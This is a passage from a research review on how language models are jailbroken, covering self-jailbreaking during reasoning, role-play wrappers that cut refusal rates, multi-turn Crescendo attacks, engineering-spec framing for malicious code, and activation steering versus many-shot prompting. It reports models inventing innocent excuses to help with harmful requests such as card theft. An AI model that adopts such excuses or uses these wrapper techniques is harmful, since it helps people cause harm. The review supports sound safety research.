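The paper reports that unsafe openings lowered scores by 36.4% on average and safe ones raised them by 91.7%. Most of that rise came from the smallest model, whose score more than tripled, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained less than two points. The drop from unsafe openings was more consistent across models. Qwen3-4B did worse even with the "safest" opening, probably because it was already much safer than the model that wrote the opening.

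Changing the content of the reasoning while keeping its word count fixed can therefore make a model much more or much less likely to refuse. No study here varies the length of the reasoning while keeping its content equally relevant to the request. The pilot on s1-32B and the measurements on Qwen3-14B suggest that length has some effect, but longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to write something that changes the outcome.

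### Self-jailbreaking

Reasoning can weaken refusal even without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that developers had trained further on harmless reasoning, mostly maths and code. The models answered fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests before this training and 60–95% after it, by a fairly low bar for harm (at least 2 on a scale of 1 to 5).

The traces often contained innocent explanations that the user had not given. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Other traces described the request as fiction, research or a hypothetical question. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found it in about 20–60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, so it explains only some of the new compliance.

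Length is an unlikely cause, because the reasoning was limited to 500 tokens. The models could also still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model noted in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal, and when asked directly, the models classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe.

To test whether the excuses themselves had an effect, Yong and Bach took 102 cases and regenerated the sentence containing the excuse until it no longer had one. They measured how much each version shifted the model's activations along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, this is good causal evidence that the excuses changed the model's internal state. Strengthening the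 perceived-harm direction after an excuse also made the model refuse more often, so the change affects the reply too.

Even in these cases, the excuses were only part of the cause. The model studied most closely, s1.1-7B, already leaned strongly towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before it began reasoning. Training on harmless reasoning had apparently made it more compliant, and the excuses then lowered the harm signal that might have led it to refuse.

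Yong and Bach largely fixed this by retraining s1.1-7B with 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies added to its 1,000 science and maths examples. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on reasoning tests. About 37% of its safe replies still came after reasoning that contained an excuse, but the training had made the model less compliant overall, so the excuses no longer changed the outcome.

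### When reasoning strengthens refusal

There is also experimental evidence that more reasoning makes a model safer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack. As reasoning increased, the success rate of many-shot attacks that tried to make the models give wrong answers to maths problems fell towards zero. In a blind test, forty human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between barely differed.

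Extra reasoning brought the clearest gains on tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as ignoring text inside marked boundaries. When an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it still succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to rewording after which the requests no longer clearly broke the rules. Extra reasoning seems to help a model apply a rule, but it can't help much if the rule doesn't clearly cover the request.

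Training also affects whether reasoning helps. Peng, Chen and colleagues developed RECAP, a method that starts some of the model's responses during training with bad reasoning already written. This reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, and the model earns a reward only if it recovers and replies well. For the distilled Llama 8B model, the safety score on a set of jailbreaks rose from 24% before training to 73% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 89% after RECAP on the same data. Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 90% to 78% with ordinary training but rose to 92% with RECAP. Starting responses with safe reasoning worked worse than ordinary training, presumably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning.

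Most other attempts to train safety reasoning have caused more needless refusals. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences, not including RECAP, and found that they mainly traded fewer harmful answers for more needless refusals. On Qwen3-8B, a method that trains a model on its own safety reasoning cut harmful compliance from 87% to 31%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. Fu and colleagues found that two methods raised needless refusals on a distilled Qwen model from 1.6% to between 36% and 41%. Both methods made the model refuse every harmful request it could find directly in a text, but were less reliable when it had to piece the request together from fragments.

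*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers one way to reconcile these results. It proposes that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust, because they can apply what they learned in training to the attack. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports results that fit this proposal. Turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate on Qwen 3.6 35B from 43.5% to 95.2%, while GPT-OSS-120B at high effort resisted every attempt under the same attack. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason about its safety policies before answering. The GPT-5-mini hijacking results fit less well, since more reasoning effort gave that model no clear protection.

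## Why does a role or scenario work when the request stays in plain view?

A wrapper surrounds a harmful request with a role, a scenario and response instructions, but anyone reading the prompt can still see what the user wants. The best evidence on why this works comes from a 2026 study of role-play, which suggests that models still detect the harm in the request, but that the wrapper reduces how much this detection affects the reply. Developers can't solve this by training models to ignore framing, because the right answer to many requests depends on how they are framed.

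### When context should change the answer

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same information can help one person and harm another. A model should help someone get into a locked phone if it's their own and they forgot the passcode, but refuse if it's an ex-partner's and they want to read the messages. A model that ignored the context would treat both users alike and give one of them the wrong response.

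*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes a small, exploratory test of this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 24 dual-use requests presented bare, with a benign context and with a harmful one. It counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The model refused 15 of the bare requests (62%). The benign context lowered this to 8 (33%), while the harmful context raised it only to 17 (71%). With one small model and so few requests, the test shows little more than that context can move refusal in the right direction.

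The test also compared the model's activations. In the later layers, activations for the bare requests it refused were more like those for the harmful versions, while activations for the ones it answered were more like those for the benign versions. The model seems to process a bare request as though the user had given a purpose.

The model cannot check a purpose that the user gives. Someone who lies about owning a phone can send exactly the same words as its real owner. A role or scenario works by supplying a purpose that seems to make an answer appropriate, often for a request that no purpose could justify.

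### Taking role-play prompts apart

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li, is the most detailed study of what a wrapper does. They wrote four wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each has three components:

- The persona comes before the request and gives the model a role and an assignment.
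- The scenario introduces the request as part of a situation.
- The suffix comes after the request and contains the task, rules and output instructions.

For every harmful request, they also wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. In an invented example, a request for a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords might become a request for a message that warns them about such tricks. Comparing the two inside the same wrapper helps separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of an unusual prompt. Nobody independently checked the benign requests, and two were faulty, but leaving those out hardly changed the results.

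The tests used 520 AdvBench requests and 400 HarmBench requests. The table shows refusal rates, averaged over the four wrappers:

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

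With the role-play wrapper, refusal fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. But on the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts also came with a short system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts didn't. The comparison can't separate the effect of removing that message from the effect of the role-play. Gemma's chat format has no place for a system message, so neither version had one, and its refusals still fell sharply. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, though it may explain some of it in the other models.

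The refusal counts are also rough. For every model except Qwen3, they come from a word-matching screen, which gave Gemma a refusal rate of 52.7% on plain AdvBench requests. In a separate run on 257 of these requests, language-model judges found a rate of 98.8%. The screen probably missed many of Gemma's refusals, so the table may understate how much the wrappers changed that model's behaviour.

Letting Qwen3-14B reason before answering barely reduced its harmful compliance with the wrapped requests. The rate fell from 97.4% to 91.1% on AdvBench and stayed at about 88% on HarmBench. Llama-3.1-70B complied less often than the 8-billion-parameter version. The security-exercise wrapper raised the larger model's harmful compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%, while the smaller model reached about 82% on a subset of the same requests.

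### The components work together

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and suffix, on 257 AdvBench requests and 200 HarmBench requests. They kept the system message the same throughout, so these results avoid the problem with the main comparison. Language-model judges sorted each reply into harmful compliance, refusal or neither. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

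| Components present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

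No component raises harmful compliance much on its own. If their separate effects added up, the full wrapper would produce about 36% harmful compliance, less than half the actual rate.

Most of the extra effect comes from combining components. The scenario raised harmful compliance by about 5 points when added to a plain request, but by about 39 when the suffix was already there. The difference, 34 points, is the interaction between scenario and suffix. With Qwen3 included, the interaction was 35.0 points. Over all four models, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4.

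With the persona present, the interaction was slightly negative, at −9.2 points. The persona plus either of the other components already produces harmful compliance about half the time, which leaves less for the last component to add, so the negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the components interfere with each other. The same limit may explain why the persona adds only 12.4 points to a prompt that already has the other two components, but adds 31 points to the scenario alone in the three-model averages.

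The scenario and the suffix may plausibly interact because they affect the reply differently. The scenario gives the model a reason to answer but still lets it reply in its usual way, including by refusing, while the suffix prescribes the form of the reply without giving a reason for it. When both are present, a refusal fits neither the story nor the instructions. This would be a case of what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Each component also contains several instructions, so the results can't show which sentence in a suffix matters.

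Refusal rate alone is a poor measure here, as the "neither" column shows. Persona with scenario and scenario with suffix had almost identical refusal rates, but their harmful compliance differed by 15 points. Many replies to persona with scenario neither refused nor gave harmful help. Adding the suffix to that combination raised harmful compliance by about 30 points but lowered refusal by only 19, so the suffix apparently also turned some vague or harmless replies into harmful ones.

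The reliability of these numbers depends on the judges. They marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, and no person checked a representative sample. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated what would happen if every uncertain reply, and every reply in the "neither" group, had the label that most changed the result. Adding the scenario to the suffix would still have an effect of at least 9.9 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario would have an effect of at least 17.9. The persona's effect and the interaction could each change sign. This test is very strict, because the errors are unlikely to all shift the result in the same direction, but it makes the two large effects more secure than the size of the interaction.

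### Harm at the request, less of it at the reply

Zhao and colleagues had found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different positions in the prompt. The role-play study asked what a wrapper does at each position. At the request, and again at the assistant start, it subtracted the average activation for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones. Call this difference *r* for plain prompts and *d* for wrapped prompts. The score is

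(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means that the wrapped prompts separate harmful from benign as strongly as the plain prompts do, in the same direction, and a score of 0 means no separation along that direction. As an example with invented numbers, suppose *r* is (4, 0) and *d* is (3, 1) at the request. The score is 12/16, or 0.75. If *r* is (5, 0) and *d* is (0.5, 1) at the assistant start, the score is 0.1.

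The real scores were close to these. They are averages over the last quarter of the layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, for requests that the models refused when asked plainly:

| Requests | Score at the request | Score at the assistant start |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, wrapper removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, wrapper removed the refusal | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
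| HarmBench, model still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The scores at the request are about the same whether or not the model went on to refuse, but the scores at the assistant start are clearly lower when it didn't refuse. This looks much more like a failure to act on recognised harm than a failure to recognise it. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, where "relay" means the proposed link between the two positions.

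The high scores at the request partly follow from the order of the text. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations there. The persona and part of the scenario come before the request and could have lowered the scores, but mostly didn't.

A low score at the assistant start doesn't prove that the information about harm is gone, either, because the score measures the gap between two averages and the model might still represent that information in another form. On AdvBench, the gap shrank to between 17% and 29% of its plain-prompt length and changed direction. Even requests the models kept refusing had lost about 70% of the original signal, so there is no obvious level below which refusal fails.

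The comparison with requests that were still refused also uses small groups, because the wrappers worked so well. With the academic wrapper, for example, Llama refused only four of the 457 AdvBench requests in the analysis. The difference persisted when the researchers used a common reference direction and dropped the smallest groups. Qwen3 never refused a wrapped request, so it couldn't be included.

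### Repairing the signal

To test whether the weaker signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and added the missing part of the harmful–benign difference back to the activations at the assistant start. They call this repair. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request with all four wrappers. Gemma refused 76–100% of them and Qwen2.5 71–100%, depending on the wrapper and the benchmark. Repair was inconsistent on Qwen3, restoring almost all of its refusals for the security-exercise wrapper on AdvBench and almost none for the military one.

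The reverse experiment suppressed the signal in plain prompts. At the strongest settings, Llama and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing about 90% or more of the requests they had refused before. On Qwen3, the same kind of suppression lowered refusal by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench and 33.7 on HarmBench.

These experiments show that activations at the assistant start can control refusal, at least in three of the models. They don't show how well repair would work on new requests, because the researchers used the same requests to compute the directions, choose the best settings and measure the results. The researchers also didn't measure how repair affects benign requests.

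A related experiment did measure that cost. It started with prompts that contained both the scenario and the suffix, and shifted the activations at the assistant start towards their average without one of the two. The researchers set the directions in advance and applied them to 258 other AdvBench requests and their benign counterparts, though most of these had appeared in earlier parts of the project. The changes are in percentage points:

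| Model | Scenario shift: harmful compliance | Scenario shift: benign refusals | Suffix shift: harmful compliance | Suffix shift: benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

The scenario shift made Gemma refuse almost everything, so it is not really a fix there. The suffix shift looks better on Llama and Qwen3, where it prevented a good deal of harmful compliance with only a small downside.

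However, Gemma's replies to benign requests were often poor even without the scenario shift. With the military wrapper, judges found 82% of them repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% useful. In one of the two layers tested, the shift made Gemma refuse every benign request, but the share of useful replies rose to 43% because many of the refusals included safe advice. Averaged over two wrappers, the judges also labelled about a third of the unshifted replies to benign requests as harmful. The study could not establish whether the wrappers led the model to produce harmful content that nobody had asked for or the judges were wrong.

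On Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues tested a narrower change that was much more selective. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads at the assistant start with those heads' outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while benign refusals rose by only 0.4. Putting these heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, so the heads account for a large part of the scenario's effect but not all of it.

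It is still unclear what the heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between these two types of prompt changed harmful compliance, but so did swapping them between differently worded prompts that all asked for analysis.

### Which scenarios weaken which models

Chowdhury and colleagues based their four wrappers on earlier jailbreaks, while Peng and colleagues derived scenarios from the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 65,536 features, strengthened the features one at a time and measured how far each lowered an internal refusal score. For each of the most effective features, they had a language model describe what the texts that most strongly activated the feature had in common, then turn that description into a scenario.

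Very few features had much effect. The strongest lowered the refusal score by about 30% in Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, but by only about 2% in Qwen3.5-9B. The types of text that activated the features also differed between models. For Ministral, 96 of the top 100 scenarios came from features most active on computer code. For Qwen, 86 came from features most active on ordinary web text, such as accounts of personal problems. Llama's top scenarios came from a more mixed set of features, including some most active on encyclopedia-style and academic text.

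When Peng and colleagues added scenarios based on Llama's features to six existing attacks, the average success rate on Llama rose by 18.2 points on one of their two benchmarks. Scenarios that a language model made up without knowing Llama's features raised it by 12.9 points, so most of the gain came from adding scenarios at all. On Qwen, scenarios based on its own features raised the average success rate by 4.4 points, while the made-up ones lowered it by 0.6.

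Some of the scenarios also worked on commercial models. In one automated attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama's scenarios raised the success rate from 62.5% to 84.0%, while the made-up ones lowered it to 35.5%. On GPT-5, Ministral's scenarios raised the success rate of another attack from 21.5% to 49.0%, but Qwen's lowered it to 10.0%. A scenario that weakens refusal in one model can evidently strengthen it in another, so testing with a few fixed wrappers may give a badly wrong estimate of how well a model is protected.

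Some pairs of features lowered the refusal score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and scenarios that combined such pairs succeeded more often on the first try. Their advantage over the best alternative was only 2.5 to 5.6 points, much smaller than the interaction between scenario and suffix in the role-play study.

### Persuasion, specifications and gradual framing

Other kinds of framing change the apparent purpose of a request without giving the model a character to play.

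Persuasion adds a social reason to comply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the sales technique of asking for something large, getting a refusal and then asking for something smaller. On requests from public benchmarks that models had refused, this produced no significant gain over asking for the smaller thing directly. The largest increase was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. In a further test on six models, the technique lowered compliance by 11.7 points when the answer would have been of practical use, and raised it by 20.5 points when the answer was only a verdict of no practical use. A larger pooled comparison found no clear gain even for the verdicts. The technique therefore looks weak as a jailbreak, but the result is little evidence about other forms of persuasion, such as appeals to authority.

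A request for harmful code can be written as an engineering specification to implement. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 104 such tasks in different forms. The models refused 74–100% of the plain requests. They still refused 38–66% when the researchers removed the obviously alarming words, but at most 9% when the researchers kept those words and used the specification format. The format therefore mattered more than the vocabulary. However, unlike a true wrapper, the specification format rewrites the request, and it also changes the role and the output instructions.

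Far fewer replies were dangerous than you would expect from the refusal rates. In one condition, Mistral-7B refused none of the 104 specifications, but 53 of its replies were degenerate text. Chen and colleagues then added an automated search for better specifications and ran the resulting code to check whether it did what was requested. By that standard, the attack succeeded 28.91% of the time on average across eight models, which is a serious rate for working malicious code.

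An attacker can introduce the framing gradually over a conversation. In Crescendo, a 2024 method, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the harmful request. Each message looks like a small extension of what the model has already said, so no single turn is an obvious point to refuse. A long conversation may also cause the assistant's persona to drift.

Crescendo's success rate depends heavily on the target model. When Peng and colleagues ran it as a baseline in 2026, it succeeded 91.5% of the time on Ministral-3-8B, 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and 9.0% on Qwen3.5-9B. The Ministral result shows little about gradual framing in particular, because the other five attacks succeeded at least 81% of the time on that model. X-Teaming, a newer method that also works over several turns, succeeded 70.5% of the time on Qwen with the same requests, so Crescendo's low rate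 there doesn't show that Qwen resists gradual framing in general.

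## How is adding context related to steering a model's activations?

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. This requires control of the running model, whereas anyone who can write a prompt can add context. Comparing the two is useful because an experimenter can vary the steering strength in small steps and measure how many examples in the prompt are needed to offset it. On simple yes/no questions, a short formula predicts their combined effect well. However, the two methods look less alike inside the model, and the formula has no term for filler text.

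### How steering works

To steer a model, an experimenter picks a layer and replaces its activation *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*. The vector *d* is a direction linked to some behaviour, and the number *m* sets how far to move along it. A positive *m* makes the behaviour more likely, and a negative *m* less likely. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to make models refuse harmless requests, they were steering with *m* = 1.

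Experimenters usually compute *d* the same way as the refusal direction, by taking the mean activation over texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the mean over similar texts that don't. For example, suppose *d* is (1, 2) and the activation is (0, 1). Steering with *m* = 0.5 moves the activation to (0.5, 2), and steering with *m* = −1 moves it to (−1, −1).

How well steering works depends a lot on which text the activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only the source of the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt worked best on average. Vectors from answers alone were among the weakest, even though the answers visibly contained the behaviour.

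### Examples as evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a single formula for both adding context and steering activations. They treat the model as if it had a "belief", meaning a probability, that the situation calls for a given behaviour, and updated it by Bayes' theorem.

The formula uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so positive log odds mean that the behaviour is more likely than not. If *c* is the behaviour and *c*′ is its absence, Bayes' theorem gives

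log odds of *c* given the context = log(P(*c*) / P(*c*′)) + log(P(context | *c*) / P(context | *c*′))

The first term is the prior, the model's leaning before it reads the context. The second is the evidence, which is positive if the context is more typical of a speaker who shows the behaviour than of one who doesn't. Bigelow and colleagues fill in the terms as follows:

1. Each example answer that doesn't fit a behaviour lowers that behaviour's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In a many-shot prompt every answer fits *c* and none fits *c*′, so *N* examples should add evidence in proportion to *N*.
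2. Real models gain less from each further example, as the power law of Anil and colleagues describes. If the *n*th example contributes in proportion to *n*^(−α), the total for *N* examples is roughly proportional to *N*^(1−α). The evidence is therefore γ*N*^(1−α), where γ is a constant.
3. Suppose the model represents the behaviour along a direction, so that the log odds rise in a straight line as the activation moves along it. Steering by *m*·*d* then adds *a*·*m*, where *a* is another constant, whatever the prompt says.
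4. A last constant, *b*, is the log odds with no examples and no steering.

Adding these together gives

log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

(The paper's signs can be confusing here. One equation puts a minus sign in front of the log odds inside the function that converts them to a probability, which seems to make examples reduce the behaviour. An appendix uses that function with its own sign reversed, so the two cancel out.)

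Bigelow and colleagues say that steering changes the prior while examples add evidence. They reason that steering adds the same amount to the log odds for every input, as a change of prior would. The arithmetic can't confirm this interpretation. Because the terms are added together, treating the steering term *a*·*m* as a fixed amount of evidence would give the same predictions.

### A worked case

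Take the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds are *m* − 4 + √*N*. The table shows the probability of the behaviour:

| Examples | Steered against it (*m* = −1) | Unsteered (*m* = 0) | Steered towards it (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 36 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
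| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The probability passes 50% when the log odds pass zero. That takes 16 examples without steering, 9 with *m* = 1 and 25 with *m* = −1. In general the crossover comes at

*N*\* = (−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the model's initial reluctance from −4 to −8 quadruples the number of examples needed, from 16 to 64.

How much a given amount of steering changes the probability depends on the number of examples in the context. Going from *m* = −1 to *m* = 1 always adds 2 to the log odds. This raises the probability from 0.7% to 5% with no examples and from 27% to 73% with 16, but hardly changes it with 64.

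This is also why behaviour can seem to change suddenly. The log odds rise gradually, and by less with each example, but the probability changes quickly only when the log odds are near zero. If both *b* and γ are four times as large, the unsteered crossover stays at 16 examples, but the probability rises from 2% at 9 examples to 98% at 25. A model that always picks its most likely answer would switch from never showing the behaviour to always showing it at the crossover.

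### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 statements, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model must say whether it would make each statement, using only "yes" or "no". For half the statements, the answer that fits the persona is "no", so the model can't match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

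The researchers tested 25 different example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 33 steering strengths, using 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They measured the probability the model gave to the answer that fits the persona. They then held out some of the steering strengths, fitted the four constants to the results from the others, and predicted the results for the held-out strengths.

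The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five sets. For the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, it was 0.97. Other models gave similar results:

| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
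| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | Not given |
| Traits the model already tends to show | 0.87 | Not given |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | Not given |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted a persona after only a few examples, so the formula isn't restricted to small models, though most of the evidence comes from them. The sentiment task has three possible labels and no persona, so it is a useful check that the formula's fit doesn't depend on persona questions.

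These correlations are high, but the test is easier than it may sound. The held-out data differed from the fitted data only in steering strength, so the formula mostly had to interpolate on a smooth surface rather than predict results for a new trait or model. Arora and colleagues had also found that several formulas fit many-shot learning curves about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that models do anything like Bayesian updating.

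None of the tests asked a model for harmful help. Applying the formula to jailbreaks assumes that "comply with harmful requests" behaves like a single yes/no trait. Results from Anil and colleagues suggest that it doesn't always, because examples from a single unrelated topic could fail even when a formula that only counts examples would predict success. Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two competing concepts as a limitation.

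The effect of steering was linear only for *m* between −3 and 3 on the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond those ranges, the answers drifted towards 50/50, even after many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. These models may represent the trait in some other way, or the vector may have been bad.

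One side experiment counts against a close link between the two methods. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. If examples push activations along the steering direction, these vectors should work at least as well as the ordinary ones. But when all the vectors were rescaled to the same length, the ones from multi-example prompts had a weaker effect. A single example in the prompt was enough to make a vector's direction differ sharply from the ordinary one's. Bigelow and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained. The extraction method may be the cause, since the prompts used to compute a vector can affect it so much. Or examples may change activations in many ways, most of them unrelated to the trait.

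### Can a long enough prompt always work?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) had earlier derived a similar formula from different assumptions in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Under those assumptions, they proved that for any behaviour the model has some chance of showing, there is a prompt that will elicit it, and that longer prompts make the behaviour more likely.

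They treat the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight *w*, and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − *w*. This is reasonable as a picture of how models learn, since the training text comes from many sources and some of them are nasty. The theorem also assumes that:

- The weight *w* is above zero. Safety training has made the bad part rare but hasn't removed it.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. However much text has come before, each new sentence written by the bad part is on average more likely under that part than under the good one, by at least a fixed amount β on a logarithmic scale.
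- The bad part really does behave badly, by a score that runs from −1 to +1.
- Nobody changes the model's weights while it runs.

The proof builds the prompt out of sentences drawn from the bad part. After *n* of them, the log odds that the model is continuing as the bad part are on average at least

log(*w* / (1 − *w*)) + β*n*

This has the same form as the belief formula without steering, except that the evidence grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Wolf and colleagues derive that a prompt of about (1/β)·(log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε)) sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's.

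Suppose, with invented numbers, that *w* is one in a million and β is 0.5. The log odds start at −13.8, so 28 sentences bring them to zero. If the bad part were ten times rarer, the attacker would need only about five more sentences. If the evidence grew with the square root of length, as in the worked case above, the same starting point would take about 760 sentences. The theorem and the belief model therefore predict the same direction of effect but can give very different estimates of how much text an attacker needs.

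Wolf and colleagues checked parts of this on Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned copies of the model to represent the good and bad components, and measured how distinguishable the copies stayed as the text grew. They then prompted the original model with text from the bad copy. Its share of good replies fell as these prompts got longer. They also found preliminary signs that safety training makes bad behaviour more distinguishable. That would raise β and so shorten the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour, partly offsetting the benefit of a lower *w*.

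The distinguishability assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Any model's output can be split mathematically into a better and a worse part, but the theorem requires the worse part to keep a recognisable character over long stretches of text. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million tries purely by chance wouldn't qualify. The theorem also implies that the behaviour keeps getting more likely, but Xhonneux et al. found that the probability of harmful output levelled off on Llama models. This suggests that at least one assumption fails for those models, or that the examples used weren't the kind of text the theorem requires. The theorem covers only what the model writes, not separate filters.

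Under the belief formula, any fixed amount of steering against a behaviour moves the crossover to a larger number of examples, from 16 to 25 in the worked case, but doesn't remove it. Steering therefore protects the model only if that many examples don't fit in the context window. This is more limited than the presentation of the theorem suggests, which is that steering might remedy the weakness because it alters a model that would otherwise be frozen.

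### Does context move activations in the same way?

All of this concerns the model's output. Two methods could have the same effect on the output while doing quite different things inside the model.

In one sense, any prompt can be written as steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) record the activations for a reply with and without an added instruction, then take the difference. Adding this difference to the activations without the instruction reproduces the instruction's effect exactly, by definition. Whether this explains anything about the instruction depends on how simple the difference is. The instruction would reduce to ordinary steering only if the difference had the same direction and size at every token.

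The condition about size fails. When they instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the activations changed a lot at some tokens and barely at others, and they saw similar patterns with other traits and models. They then built a steering method that keeps a single direction but calculates the steering strength from each activation. It did better than ordinary steering on three benchmarks, which suggests that the uneven strength matters for the behaviour. However, their assumptions didn't hold for every instruction.

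*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that changing one token's representation can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on the output of a single attention head, if everything else in the model stays fixed. In a real model everything else does change, so the result links adding context to steering activations at one point in the network, not across a whole reply.

The most direct challenge comes from *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), which proves that a steered activation is almost surely one that no prompt can produce. Prompts are made of tokens from a fixed list, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space. Steering shifts one of these points by a vector, and the result is almost certainly not one of the others. In the same way, adding a randomly chosen decimal to a whole number almost never gives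 a whole number.

Mishra and colleagues name the belief account and take this as evidence against it. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the theorem rules out only an exact match. A prompt might still come close enough to produce the same reply, a question they leave to future work. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round their numbers.

Their experiment with examples is more relevant. They steered Llama-3.2-1B away from refusing ten harmful requests and recorded its activations. Then they removed the steering, put between 1 and 64 examples of harmful exchanges before the same requests, and compared the activations at the same tokens. The two sets were closest with no examples and moved further apart as the number grew, even though the attack began to succeed at 32 to 64 examples. If examples worked like steering, the two sets should have moved closer together.

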